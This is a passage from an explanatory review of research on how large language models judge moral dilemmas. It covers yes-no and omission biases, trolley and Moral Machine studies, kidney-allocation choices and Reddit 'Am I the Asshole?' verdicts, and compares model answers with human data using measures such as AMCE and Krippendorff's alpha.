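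Omission bias is the easier of the two biases to defend. Many moral philosophers think that doing harm is worse than allowing it, so a model's omission bias may be defensible, though hardly when the action harms nobody and breaks no rule. The other bias can lead a model to recommend both leaving the meeting and staying in it, which no moral theory supports.

In their fourth study, Cheung and colleagues looked for the source of the biases by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, Meta's post-trained chatbot, and Centaur, which was trained on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot showed strong omission and yes–no biases. Centaur is a useful control because it shows that further training does not always produce them. Maier told PsyPost that developers had introduced the biases while training for what companies and users considered good chatbot behaviour. This is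 plausible, since raters may prefer cautious replies, but the study compares versions of a single model and does not show which part of post-training was responsible. A base model may also answer such questions close to randomly, which would hide any bias it had.

### The pull of "no" in newer models

A leaning towards "no" also appears in tasks scored for accuracy. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found that models leaned towards "no" whether it meant agreement or disagreement. Braun had expected them to agree too readily, as survey respondents often do. In English, replacing neutral A/B options with "yes" and "no" raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model.

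The models in these studies are now old. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) tested ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models from 2025 and 2026 on 20 dilemmas, 19 of them taken word for word from Cheung and colleagues' materials. Huang ran the models in 23 configurations, which differed mainly in how much reasoning they allowed before the answer, and collected about 1.35 million responses.

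The main test asked the model whether it approved of a course of action and, separately, whether it opposed it. Huang took the probability that the model endorsed the course with the better outcome when endorsing it meant answering "yes", and subtracted the probability when endorsing it meant answering "no". A consistent respondent scores 0, and one that always answers "no" scores −1. Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91. It answered "no" to both questions nearly every time, although Huang could not decode all of its replies.

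"No" was also the second option on the page, so Huang reversed the order and attributed −0.70 of the score to the word and −0.21 to its position. GPT-5.6-Luna scored −0.08, close enough to zero to pass an ordinary test. But when "A" and "B" stood for "yes" and "no", in every combination, it favoured the affirmative answer by 0.42 whatever the question. Huang presents this in the main text as a hidden bias towards saying yes, but the supplement shows that it depends on the wording. The effect fell to between 0.07 and 0.13, and was no longer distinguishable from zero, when Huang rewrote the whole question, as Cheung and colleagues had done, instead of changing "approve" to "oppose".

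Reasoning before answering helped some models considerably. It moved Sonnet 4.5's score 0.70 closer to zero, and Opus 5 had only small biases at its maximum reasoning setting. But Sonnet 4.6 kept its bias towards a particular word even at maximum. The yes–no problem therefore persists in some current configurations, and a model's release date does not reliably predict which ones.

The choice of dilemmas also affects the size of the bias. Huang estimated each model's stance, $\theta$, from numerical ratings of how acceptable the two courses were, and then fitted

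$$p_{\pm} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta \pm m)/s}}$$

where $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the probabilities of endorsing the better-outcome course under the two wordings, $m$ is the push from the wording, and $s$ is small if the model answers decisively. Take $m = 0.4$ and $s = 0.3$. On a dilemma where the model is evenly torn ($\theta = 0$) the probabilities are 0.79 and 0.21, a gap of 58 points. Where it clearly favours one course ($\theta = 0.9$) they are 0.99 and 0.84, a gap of 15. The same susceptibility looks almost four times as large on the harder case, so the gaps that different studies report are not directly comparable.

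Huang also let the models state a decision in their own words and used two other models to classify the replies. Both classifying models found a clear commitment in 97.5% of 23,035 replies. Within each configuration, these decisions typically correlated at 0.87 with the numerical ratings. The models therefore seem to have fairly stable stances on these dilemmas, and much of their inconsistency comes from having to answer "yes" or "no".

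### Whether models lean utilitarian

A model with an omission bias looks deontological when the better outcome requires action and utilitarian when it requires no action. This bias explains some of the disagreement over whether language models favour utilitarian answers, and prompts and refusals explain more of it.

Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, compared GPT-4o with o1-mini, a 2024 model that reasons before it answers. They sent each model 1,000 requests per dilemma. The prompt named the Trolley Problem without describing it, asked "Should I pull the lever?", and requested a yes or no and the number of deaths. GPT-4o answered yes 41.5% of the time and o1-mini 99.2%. GPT-4o never said yes to pushing the man off the footbridge, while o1-mini said yes in 40.1% of replies, said no in 19.4%, and refused to answer in 33.1%. The researchers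 concluded that ChatGPT had become decisively more utilitarian as its logical ability grew. That would fit Greene's link between deliberation and utilitarian judgement in people.

In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) repeated the test with GPT-4o, the smaller GPT-4o-mini, and two reasoning models from early 2025, o3-mini and o3. Himmelreich also varied the prompt slightly, making 100 requests for each version. One version described the dilemma instead of naming it, and another asked whether the act was morally permissible. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers.

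| Model | Switch: original | Switch: described | Switch: permissible? | Footbridge: original | Footbridge: described | Footbridge: permissible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 100 | 99 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 100 | 100 | 7 | 0 | 92 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 100 | 100 | 2 | 71 | 53 |
| o3 | 86 | 94 | 97 | 5 | 43 | 9 |

In the switch case, the difference between GPT-4o and the reasoning models disappears under either new wording. GPT-4o had mostly refused or avoided the original question rather than objected to the sacrifice. Himmelreich attributes the safety refusals to the request for advice, "Should I...?". That cannot be the full explanation, because the described version changed only the opening of the prompt and kept the request for advice, yet GPT-4o answered yes every time. GPT-4o seems to have refused or avoided the question only when the prompt combined the bare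 name of a famous dilemma with a request for advice.

Himmelreich's other argument is weaker. It uses GPT-4o-mini, which does no reasoning but said yes to the original switch question every time, as evidence against the link with reasoning. But the model also said yes when the prompt reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no", as Himmelreich notes, so its answers may have had little to do with the trolley.

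The footbridge results partly support Pfeffer and colleagues. When the prompt described the case, o3-mini approved of pushing in 71% of replies and o3 in 43%, while neither non-reasoning model ever did. But o3's figure fell to 9% when the question was about permissibility, the wording on which GPT-4o-mini jumped to 92%. The original prompt also gave unstable results over time. The same version of GPT-4o said yes to the switch question 30% of the time on 5 March 2026 and 14% nine days later, a larger change than sampling error would normally produce.

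Himmelreich calls the models' near-unanimous answers in the switch case a "utilitarian default", but that label is too strong. Most people also approve of throwing the switch, and someone who accepts the doctrine of double effect can do so without being a utilitarian. GPT-4o approved of throwing the switch 99 or 100% of the time under the clearer prompts and of pushing 0% of the time. Humans tend to give the same answers, but they disagree more.

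Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, used a wider range of cases and found no general utilitarian leaning. They put 12 scenarios to ChatGPT 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet through the ordinary web interface and compared the replies with existing data from 1,675 Iranian bilinguals. In a version of the trolley problem with three options, 27% of the people chose to push the man, 34% to flip the switch and 39% to do nothing. Both models chose to flip the switch. When the only options were to push or do nothing, both models refused to push, though more than a third of the people would have done so.

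In several scenarios, respondents rated a direct harm, an indirect harm and inaction from 1 (not at all moral) to 7 (very moral). In one, five patients need a ventilator that a young man is using. ChatGPT gave 2 to removing him from it, 4 to sharing it in a way that would slowly deprive him of oxygen, and 1 to doing nothing. Claude's ratings were 4, 5 and 2. Most people also gave inaction the lowest rating, and 52% rated the indirect option 5 or higher. On other direct harms, the models were stricter than many people in some scenarios and more lenient in others. One model gave 1 and the other 2 to taking a comatose patient's organs to save five others, while sizeable groups of people rated this at each end of the scale. But when a driver could save a mother and her two children by swerving and killing an elderly woman, Claude rated swerving 6 and ChatGPT 3, while about a third of people gave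 it 1.

The models' low ratings for inaction do not necessarily contradict Cheung and colleagues, because the questions were different. A respondent who rates each option separately can call letting five people die terrible, yet still choose it over killing someone when forced to pick. Some of Barabadi and colleagues' labels also need care. They count lying on a CV to get a job and keeping the money from a lost wallet as utilitarian choices, and the models' refusals as deontological. But a utilitarian has no particular reason to approve of either act, since it benefits the agent and harms somebody else.

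The study also gives little evidence of how stable the models' answers are. Its tables give one answer per model and question, and the researchers pressed the models to choose when they refused. ChatGPT 5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the same choices as the older versions in 82% and 71% of cases, respectively. Single answers can't show whether the differences came from changes between versions or ordinary variation between runs.

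### Separating concern for outcomes from concern about harm

Even a stable approval rate has more than one possible explanation. Respondents may approve of pushing the man because they think five lives matter more than one, or because killing him does not seem especially bad to them. Himmelreich cites 2015 research by Kahane and colleagues, which found that people's "utilitarian" answers to sacrificial dilemmas did not reflect impartial concern for the greater good.

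Conway and Gawronski (2013) used process dissociation, a technique from memory research, to address this in people. It uses two kinds of case. In an incongruent case, harming one person gives the better outcome, so concern for outcomes favours the harm and concern about harm opposes it. In a congruent case, the harm does not give the better outcome, for example when pushing the man would spare five people only some bruises, so both concerns oppose it.

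Let $U$ be the probability that concern for outcomes settles the answer. If it does not, concern about harm settles it with probability $D$, and if neither does, the respondent accepts the harm. Then

$$P(\text{reject harm, congruent}) = U + (1-U)D$$

$$P(\text{reject harm, incongruent}) = (1-U)D$$

Subtracting the second from the first gives $U$, and dividing the second by $1-U$ gives $D$. Suppose one respondent rejects harm in 80% of congruent cases and 30% of incongruent ones. Then $U = 0.80 - 0.30 = 0.50$ and $D = 0.30/0.50 = 0.60$. Another rejects harm in 95% and 30%, which gives $U = 0.65$ and $D = 0.30/0.35$, or about 0.86. Both accept the sacrifice in 70% of standard dilemmas, so they would look equally utilitarian in a study that used only those. But the second respondent cares more about outcomes and is also more averse to doing harm, and these two differences cancel out in the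 standard dilemmas.

Process dissociation would give misleading results for a model that tends to answer "no". If "no" always means rejecting the harm, and the first respondent also answers "no" automatically 20% of the time, the rejection rates rise to $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.80 = 0.84$ and $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.30 = 0.44$. The formulas then give $U = 0.40$ and $D = 0.73$, so the habit of answering "no" looks like a stronger objection to harm and a weaker concern for outcomes. A general preference for inaction would have the same effect.

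Gawronski and colleagues (2017) extended the method to account for inaction. Their CNI model estimates sensitivity to consequences ($C$), sensitivity to moral norms ($N$) and a general preference for inaction ($I$). It needs four versions of each dilemma, in which the norm either forbids or requires the action and the action's benefits are either larger or smaller than its harms. The respondent follows the consequences with probability $C$. Otherwise, they follow the norm with probability $N$. If they follow neither, they do nothing with probability $I$. The model gives these probabilities of inaction:

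| | Benefits exceed costs | Costs exceed benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Norm forbids acting | $(1-C)N + (1-C)(1-N)I$ | $C + (1-C)N + (1-C)(1-N)I$ |
| Norm requires acting | $(1-C)(1-N)I$ | $C + (1-C)(1-N)I$ |

If $C = 0.3$, $N = 0.5$ and $I = 0.6$, the respondent does nothing in 56% and 86% of the cases in the top row and 21% and 51% of those in the bottom row. The difference within either row is 30 points, which equals $C$. The difference between the rows is 35 points, which equals $(1-C)N$ and so gives $N$. The remaining 21% equals $(1-C)(1-N)I$ and so gives $I$.

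Barabadi and colleagues' scenarios included four versions of one dilemma that followed this design, about a hospital director whose son has COVID-19. In the first version, removing the son from a ventilator would save five patients, and in the second the benefit was much smaller. The other two asked whether to move him to a better hospital, which would save his life but infect nurses, harmlessly in the third version and fatally in the fourth. ChatGPT acted in the first and third and refused in the second and fourth, as a respondent with $C = 1$ would. Claude acted only in the first. If Claude's answers were certain, no values of $C$, $N$ and $I$ fit that pattern, because the consequences changed its answer in the ventilator versions but not in the transfer versions. Barabadi and colleagues did not estimate the parameters for the AI models, and doing so properly would take many dilemmas and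 repeated runs. Anyone who reads ChatGPT's four answers as pure concern for consequences would also have to explain why it refused to push the man off the footbridge. Both methods assume that the same parameter values hold across all the dilemmas.

Cheung, Pfeffer, Himmelreich, Huang and Fränken's teams did not report $U$ and $D$ or CNI estimates either. Keshmirian and colleagues (2025) came closer to separating the components in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*. They had models discuss dilemmas in pairs and threes, and found that the groups approved of harmful sacrifices more than single models did. Human groups show a similar shift, but approval rates alone would not reveal that the causes seem to differ. The human shift seems to come from greater attention to outcomes, while the models' shift came from weaker sensitivity to norms or from greater impartiality, depending on the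 model.

### Imagined harm and real harm

Participants in all of these studies were asked what someone would do or ought to do. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets tested whether people's answers predict what they do in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (2018). Volunteers first responded to hypothetical dilemmas. Later, in a laboratory, they faced two cages, one with five mice and one with a single mouse. The five would receive a painful but non-lethal shock unless the volunteer pressed a button to send it to the single mouse instead. The volunteers believed the shock was real, but no mouse received one.

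Eighty-four percent of those who faced the cages pressed the button. In a separate group that only imagined the situation, 66% said they would. The volunteers' earlier answers to hypothetical dilemmas did not predict who pressed, but they partly predicted how people felt and thought about the decision.

Plunkett and Greene (2019) replied that Bostyn and colleagues had overlooked evidence of a connection in their own data and had misunderstood what trolley dilemmas do best, which is to reveal the processes behind a judgement. The second point is a fair defence of using the dilemmas in psychology, but it gives little support to using a chatbot's trolley answers to predict its conduct.

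The correlation in this experiment would probably be weak even if hypothetical answers carried some information about real behaviour. Each person made only one real choice, and because 84% chose the same way, there was little variation to predict. Redirecting a shock resembles the switch case far more than the footbridge case, and people may apply different standards to mice and to human lives. The experiment shows that a person's trolley answers are a poor guide to a single decision of this kind, but not that moral judgements never predict behaviour.

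In *TPvG*, Zhang, Yu and Liu (2026) adapted a different experiment for language models. In the original, by FeldmanHall and colleagues (2012), people could keep money or spend it to reduce another person's electric shocks. Zhang, Yu and Liu tested 11 models, most of them from 2024, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and several versions of Llama and Qwen. When the models were given a description of the situation and asked once what they would do, they kept an average of £0.36. When they decided how much to spend on each trial in a series, they kept an average of £7.28. The amount GPT-4o kept rose from nothing to £8.14, while two of the Qwen models kept nothing in any version.

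Differences in the question may explain part of this change. In the single version, the question is "What would you choose to do?", which invites a statement of principle, while each trial in the series requires an amount. In one version of the series, GPT-4o kept exactly £10 in every run, which suggests that it applied a fixed rule rather than making a new decision on each trial.

When the prompt also described how the victim's hand moved after each shock, the models' average fell to £4.86. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, people instead kept more money as the situation became more concrete. They state the opposite about people in their introduction, but the comparison agrees with FeldmanHall and colleagues' main conclusion, that people facing real rewards did harm they had rejected on paper. The human figures come from the original study, not a matched text version, so the contrast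 is only rough. The models' "real" condition was also just a written story, with no money and no one to hurt. A closer counterpart to the mouse experiment would give a model control of software, let it believe its commands had consequences, and compare what it did with what it had said it would do.

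## Choices between people who differ in many respects

In most sacrificial dilemmas, the people at risk are interchangeable, so the answers can show whether a respondent would kill one person to save five, but not whether they would rather save a child than a pensioner. Testing every combination of attributes separately would take too many cases, since nine attributes with two values each give 512 kinds of option. Researchers therefore use a conjoint design. Respondents choose between two options whose attributes vary at random, and researchers estimate the weight of every attribute from the same set of choices.

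Random assignment separates the effect of one attribute from the effects of the others. If a program decides by chance which groups contain children, the groups with and without children will, on average, be equally large and equally likely to be crossing on a red light. Any difference in how often respondents spare them must then come from age. The inference fails when the program does not balance the attributes, as Oh and Demberg found when larger groups appeared mostly under "Case 1".

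### The average marginal component effect

For an attribute $k$, the AMCE is

$$\text{AMCE}_k = \text{average of } \big[P(\text{spared} \mid \text{has } k) - P(\text{spared} \mid \text{lacks } k)\big]$$

where the average runs over all the values that the other attributes take. If people spare options with an attribute 80% of the time and options without it 20% of the time, the AMCE is 0.6. For a model that spares them 95% and 5% of the time, it is 0.9. The model's preference has the same direction as people's but much greater force, because people go against it in one choice out of five and the model in one out of twenty. An AMCE of zero means that the attribute makes no difference on average, and a negative one means that respondents favour the opposite.

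An AMCE is an average, so it can hide differences between situations and between people. Suppose a respondent spares the young 90% of the time when everyone is crossing legally, but only half the time when the young are crossing on red. The effects of youth are 0.8 and 0, so if both situations are equally common the AMCE is 0.4, which is wrong for both. A population's AMCE of 0.6 for humans over pets could come from individuals who each save the humans 80% of the time, or from 80% who always save the humans and 20% who always save the pets.

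### The Moral Machine survey

Most of the data on human choices in this field comes from *The Moral Machine experiment*, which Awad, Dsouza and colleagues published in *Nature* in October 2018. They collected 40 million decisions in ten languages from people in 233 countries and territories. Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World* reports 2.3 million volunteers, or about 17 decisions each. Because the volunteers chose to play an online game, they were not a representative sample of any country, and Western participants predominated.

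In a typical scenario, a car with failed brakes can go straight on and kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing on red, or swerve into a barrier and kill the man, woman and boy inside it. The two groups in a scenario differ in species, age, gender, fitness, social status or number. The scenarios also vary in whether the car must swerve, whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. On average, people preferred to save humans over pets, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old. They had weaker preferences for saving people of high status, physically fit people and women.

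Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that the trolley-style format produces much of this apparent preference for unequal treatment. When participants in similar dilemmas had a neutral option, many chose it. Suppose 60% of respondents want the car to treat young and old alike, so they pick at random when forced to choose, while the other 40% always save the young. The young then survive in 70% of choices and the AMCE is 0.4, even though most respondents want equal treatment.

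Azim Shariff, a co-author of the survey, defended the dilemmas to Inside Science. He said that a car's position on the road rarely forces a choice between two lives, but over millions of journeys it will affect whether more cyclists or more passengers die. This is a good defence of asking about passengers and pedestrians, but a weaker one of asking about social status, because the distance a car keeps from cyclists does not depend on their status.

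### How far models are from people

Takemoto's 2024 test of four models, *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, introduced the measure that later studies use. It takes the nine AMCEs of a model, $a_k$, and those of people, $h_k$, and computes the Euclidean distance between them:

$$D = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{9}(a_k - h_k)^2}$$

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made the choices closest to people's, and PaLM 2 made the least similar ones. PaLM 2 slightly preferred to save the smaller group. When asked why, it often replied that fewer people would die, when in fact more would. It gave the same reason for choices between groups of equal size. These results are now out of date, and the imbalance in the scenarios makes the weaker preferences doubtful.

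*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2025) extended the test to 52 models, most of them from 2023 and 2024. The January 2024 version of GPT-4 had the smallest distance, 0.6. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 models scored 0.7 to 0.8, Claude 3 Opus and Sonnet 1.2, and the two smaller Gemma 2 models about 2.0.

As a baseline, a model that chose at random would have an AMCE of zero on every attribute, and its distance from the study's rounded human values would be about 1.1. Claude 3 Opus was slightly further from the human values than that. It had definite preferences, but some of them ran against the human ones, including a preference for people who were unfit or of low status. The distance measure also treats a preference that is 0.3 too strong the same as one that is 0.3 too weak, so it does not show whether a model's preferences are stronger or weaker than people's.

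Larger open models tended to be closer to human preferences (the rank correlation between size and distance was −0.54), and those above 10 billion parameters had the same median distance as proprietary models, 0.9. There were many exceptions. Llama 3.2 was closer to people at 1 billion parameters than at 3 billion, and Llama 3 8B had a distance of 0.8, while its successor of the same size, Llama 3.1 8B, had a distance of 1.6. Updates to proprietary models could reverse a preference. Early versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash favoured passengers over pedestrians, with an AMCE of −0.7, but a later version favoured pedestrians, with an AMCE of 0.7. People favour pedestrians by about 0.1.

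### Does agreement grow with size?

Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested the effect of size on 75 model configurations, from 0.27 billion to about 1,000 billion parameters. Nearly all the models dated from 2024 and 2025. The best-fitting curve was a power law,

$$D \propto S^{-0.10}$$

where $S$ is the number of parameters. A tenfold increase in size multiplies the distance by $10^{-0.10}$, or 0.79, a reduction of about 21%. Halving the distance takes a model $2^{10}$, or roughly a thousand, times larger.

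Model size accounted for half of the variation in distance. A logarithmic curve fitted almost as well ($R^2$ of 0.47 against 0.50), so the evidence for a downward trend is much stronger than the evidence for this particular law. Developers of the proprietary models do not disclose their sizes, so Takemoto used published estimates. Release date made no detectable difference after Takemoto controlled for size and model family, but almost all the models were released within two years of each other.

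Models that reason at length before answering were closer to people, especially if they were small. The fitted coefficients imply that reasoning reduces the distance by about 30% for a model with 1 billion parameters and 9% for one with 100 billion, and that the benefit disappears at around 550 billion. This last figure is very uncertain because few models are that large.

Takemoto interprets the trend as moral judgement improving with scale, but it could also come from larger models being less biased towards particular answer labels. Both later studies used the 2024 study's prompts and method of generating scenarios. If the scenarios were still imbalanced, a small model that mostly answered "Case 1" would seem to favour pets and the elderly, and its answers would differ greatly from people's. Larger models are less influenced by labels, so their answers would be closer to people's even if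 their moral views were no more human. Takemoto avoided base models because they often follow instructions badly, but this may not have removed the bias, since Oh and Demberg found strong label effects in small post-trained models.

Recall is another possible explanation. A model is unlikely to have read the exact scenarios, which are random combinations, but newspapers and scientific papers have reported the survey's overall findings since 2018, and a larger model may know them better. Repeating the scaling study with balanced scenarios and several prompt formats would show whether the result depends on those design choices, but not whether it comes from recall.

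### Who gets the kidney?

Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) tested how models trade attributes off against one another in *Who Gets the Kidney?*. They presented it in June 2026 at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. Each question described two patients who both needed the only available kidney. The human answers came from three earlier experiments, whose participants had no specified medical training, according to Penn State's news report on the study (Fetzer, 2026). The nine models were from 2024 and 2025 and included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1.

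The first experiment used 14 pairs of patients who differed in age, daily drinks before diagnosis and number of dependents. Models generally agreed with the human majority when the patients differed only in age or only in drinking, but agreed less on dependents. Most people favoured the patient with more dependents, while Claude 3.5 Haiku usually favoured the one with fewer. Across all 14 pairs, 17.3% of human answers went against the majority for that pair. For the models with reported figures, the share of minority answers ranged from 0.2% for Llama 3.3 70B to 6.2% for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

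In the temperature check, six models gave one answer on two of the 14 pairs at temperature 1 and the opposite answer at both 0 and 2, nearly always unanimously. Temperature alone is very unlikely to cause this reversal, so something else probably differed between the runs, such as which patient was labelled "A". The patients in one of these pairs differed only in drinking and those in the other only in dependents, so the findings on those two attributes are less secure than the finding on age.

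A second experiment tested which attribute takes priority, using eight patient profiles that combined age (30 or 70), drinking (one drink a month or five a day) and health (no other major problem, or skin cancer in remission). Each of 289 people judged all 28 possible pairs, and each model did so 30 times. People generally put age before drinking, but they would choose a healthy older patient who rarely drank over a younger one who drank heavily and had had cancer. Several models hardly made such trade-offs. They followed something close to a lexicographic rule, choosing by one attribute and using the next only to break ties.

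The table compares two models with strict versions of such rules. It gives the percentage of contests that each profile won.

| Patient | Strict rule: age first | DeepSeek-R1 | Strict rule: drinking first | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young, rarely drinks, healthy | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Young, rarely drinks, cancer | 86 | 81 | 86 | 85 |
| Young, drinks heavily, healthy | 71 | 72 | 43 | 43 |
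| Young, drinks heavily, cancer | 57 | 53 | 29 | 34 |
| Old, rarely drinks, healthy | 43 | 47 | 71 | 68 |
| Old, rarely drinks, cancer | 29 | 31 | 57 | 51 |
| Old, drinks heavily, healthy | 14 | 16 | 14 | 11 |
| Old, drinks heavily, cancer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

Dickerson and colleagues write that DeepSeek-R1 preferred the younger patient regardless of the other attributes. Judging by the win rates, it did so in about 96% of choices between a younger and an older patient, so this is only a slight overstatement. Llama 3.3 favoured the lighter drinker about as consistently.

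The models tended to rely on one deciding attribute, but which attribute they relied on was less stable. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku put drinking before age when their earlier answers remained in the conversation, but both used a strict age-first rule when each question came in a new conversation. A hospital that tested one of these models in one format could therefore get a different order of priority when using it in the other.

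A third set of questions included some that had divided people in earlier research. Models matched people closely when one patient was better on every attribute, but often sided with the human minority when the attributes conflicted. They gave more weight than people did to expected years of life gained and to hours of work after the transplant, and less to time on the waiting list. In the models' choices, a patient's dependents often did not outweigh a record of serious crime. Siding with the minority is only weak evidence of misalignment when people split almost evenly, but the models leaned in a consistent direction, which random error would not produce.

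### When a coin flip is an option

Dickerson and colleagues then repeated the first experiment with a third option, "Flip a coin". People chose it fairly often across all the pairs, but the models rarely chose it, and several never did. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it most often of the models, but still much less often than people. Replacing the coin with "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Neither patient deserves the kidney", "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" changed how often some models chose the third option, but they still rarely did.

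People may choose the coin for reasons other than indecision. Someone may firmly believe that a lottery is the only fair way to choose between two people who will otherwise die. Hadi Hosseini, who led the study, suggested to Fetzer that people may not want to be responsible for the outcome. A model that never chooses the coin may therefore lack doubt, a belief in lotteries or a wish to avoid responsibility, and each would call for a different remedy.

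Training on human choices made models flip the coin more often, but often not in the cases where people did. The researchers took 40 decisions from each of 132 people, trained four open models on the first 30 and tested them on the last 10. Without the coin option, Qwen-3-14B's accuracy rose from 58% to 77%. A decision tree, a simple chain of yes–no tests fitted to the same choices, reached 78%, so the language model's broader knowledge gave it no measurable advantage. When the coin was available, more than 60% of the trained models' flips were in cases where the person had made a choice, and the models failed to flip in more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped.

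Dickerson and colleagues regard this as a failure to learn when indecision is appropriate. They may be right, but the comparison needs a measure of how consistently people answer the same dilemma. If the same person would flip a coin on one day and choose on another, no model could predict well when people would flip. The researchers cite earlier work that found people's answers to kidney dilemmas unstable, so even the best possible accuracy could be quite low.

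### Whether amplified preferences are a fault

An amplified preference could be partly an artefact of the sampling temperature. Halving the temperature squares a model's odds of choosing one option over the other, which would raise an AMCE of 0.6 to 0.88. A model could thus weigh humans against pets exactly as people do and still seem much more extreme, only because its answers are less random.

If this were the whole explanation, the same amount of sharpening would account for all of a model's preferences. The 52-model study's figures for GPT-4 allow a rough test. When exactly one option has the attribute, an AMCE of $x$ corresponds to a split of $(1+x)/2$ to $(1-x)/2$. We can then calculate the power to which people's odds must be raised to give GPT-4's odds.

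| Preference | People | GPT-4 | Power needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.6 | over 0.9 | over 2.1 |
| Lawful over unlawful | 0.3 | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| Women over men | 0.1 | 0.4 | 4.2 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| Fit over unfit | 0.2 | −0.1 | none |

Squaring the human odds roughly gives GPT-4's odds in the first two rows. GPT-4's preferences for women and pedestrians are stronger than squaring would predict, although rounding in the human figures makes the exact powers unreliable. Raising the odds to a higher power can't reverse a preference, so the last row shows that GPT-4 and people preferred opposite options. GPT-4 seems to have been more decisive than people and to have differed from them in what it valued.

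The forced-choice format may also have produced part of the pattern, but not all of it, because it affects people too. In the kidney study, people used the option to avoid choosing when they had it, while models mostly did not. The instructions did ask models for only a selection in a fixed format, so they could not say that the patients were nearly equal. Asking a model how strongly it favours one patient, or what share of people would choose each, would test for doubt more directly than counting its choices.

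Dickerson and colleagues argue that one model's distribution of answers should be compared with the public's because hospitals or companies would query the same deployed model again and again. A single person who always saves the younger patient is as rigid as DeepSeek-R1, but rigidity in a model used this way is worrying because the minority view would lose every time. That is still a poor reason to want a model that imitates the public by answering at random. If 80% of people would give the kidney to patient A, a system that chose A on four days out of five would treat identical pairs of patients differently for no reason. Dickerson and colleagues make a better recommendation, which is to show several plausible choices along with how often people favour each, and to leave a real option to defer.

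### Copying preferences about age and status

So far a short distance from people has counted as a good result, but that depends on which preferences the model shares. The German ethics commission on automated driving calls for equal treatment whatever a person's demographic characteristics. Suppose a model followed this rule, with AMCEs of zero for age, gender, status and fitness, and matched people perfectly on the other five attributes. With the rounded human values of 0.5, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, its distance would be

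$$\sqrt{0.5^2 + 0.1^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.2^2} \approx 0.62$$

which is no better than the January 2024 version of GPT-4. The measure penalises the model for refusing to discriminate, and it would score better if it began to favour executives.

The clearest example of a preference that developers should not copy is sparing people because of their status. It conflicts with equal treatment, and Bigman and Gray's criticism suggests that many respondents would not endorse it if they could decline to choose. This objection applies only to particular preferences, so it is narrower than the general case against using human judgement as the standard.

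Age is more difficult, particularly for kidneys, because a younger recipient can usually expect more years of life from the organ. Someone may therefore favour the young without thinking that an old person's life matters less. But that reason would sometimes favour a healthy 70-year-old over a very ill 30-year-old, so a model that nearly always picks the younger patient is not following it. Heavy drinking is similarly ambiguous. Respondents may count it against a patient because it may predict a worse transplant outcome or simply because they blame the drinker, and the study's descriptions do not separate the two reasons. An experiment that stated the expected years of benefit and varied age and drinking independently would show which reasons people and models were using.

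## Everyday conflicts, value questionnaires and cultural differences

Many people ask chatbots whether they treated a relative or a flatmate badly, while few will ever have to decide who gets a kidney. Their accounts of these everyday conflicts are long and one-sided. People often disagree about who was at fault, so a model's score depends on whose judgements the researcher compares its answers with.

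Much of the data comes from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?". A user describes a conflict, and commenters say whether the fault lies with the poster, the other party, both or neither, or ask for more information. Under the forum's rules, the comment with the highest score (upvotes minus downvotes) determines the official verdict.

### Agreement between models and with Reddit

Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, gave 10,826 posts from October 2022 to March 2023 to seven models, all released by early 2024. The models had to choose one of the forum's five verdicts and explain it in a paragraph. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha,

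$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the observed rate of disagreement and $D_e$ is the rate that random pairing of the same verdicts would produce. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. The last column of the table gives the alpha between repeated runs of the same model.

| | Only the other party at fault | Only the poster at fault | Self-consistency (α) |
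|---|---|---|---|
| Redditors | 76% | 17% | – |
| GPT-4 | 75% | 13% | 0.85 |
| Claude Haiku | 87% | 8% | 0.89 |
| PaLM 2 Bison | 88% | 7% | 0.65 |
| Gemma 7B | 61% | 15% | 0.41 |
| GPT-3.5 | 55% | 31% | 0.60 |
| Mistral 7B | 8% | 6% | 0.71 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1% | 79% | 0.37 |

Alpha corrects for the agreement expected by chance when a model gives almost everyone the same verdict. These figures imply that Llama 2 repeated its own verdict nearly 80% of the time, but its alpha was only 0.37 because it blamed most posters. GPT-4 agreed best with Reddit's official verdicts, with an alpha of 0.34, which corresponds to matching them on roughly three quarters of posts. A program that always blamed the other party would match about as many, but its alpha would be slightly below zero because it could never identify the posters whom Redditors blamed.

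Answers mostly agreed much more across repeated runs of the same model than between different models. GPT-3.5 had an alpha of 0.31 with GPT-4 but only 0.13 with Claude Haiku, and Llama 2 and Mistral disagreed with every other model more than chance would predict. Random variation between runs therefore cannot explain most of the differences between models.

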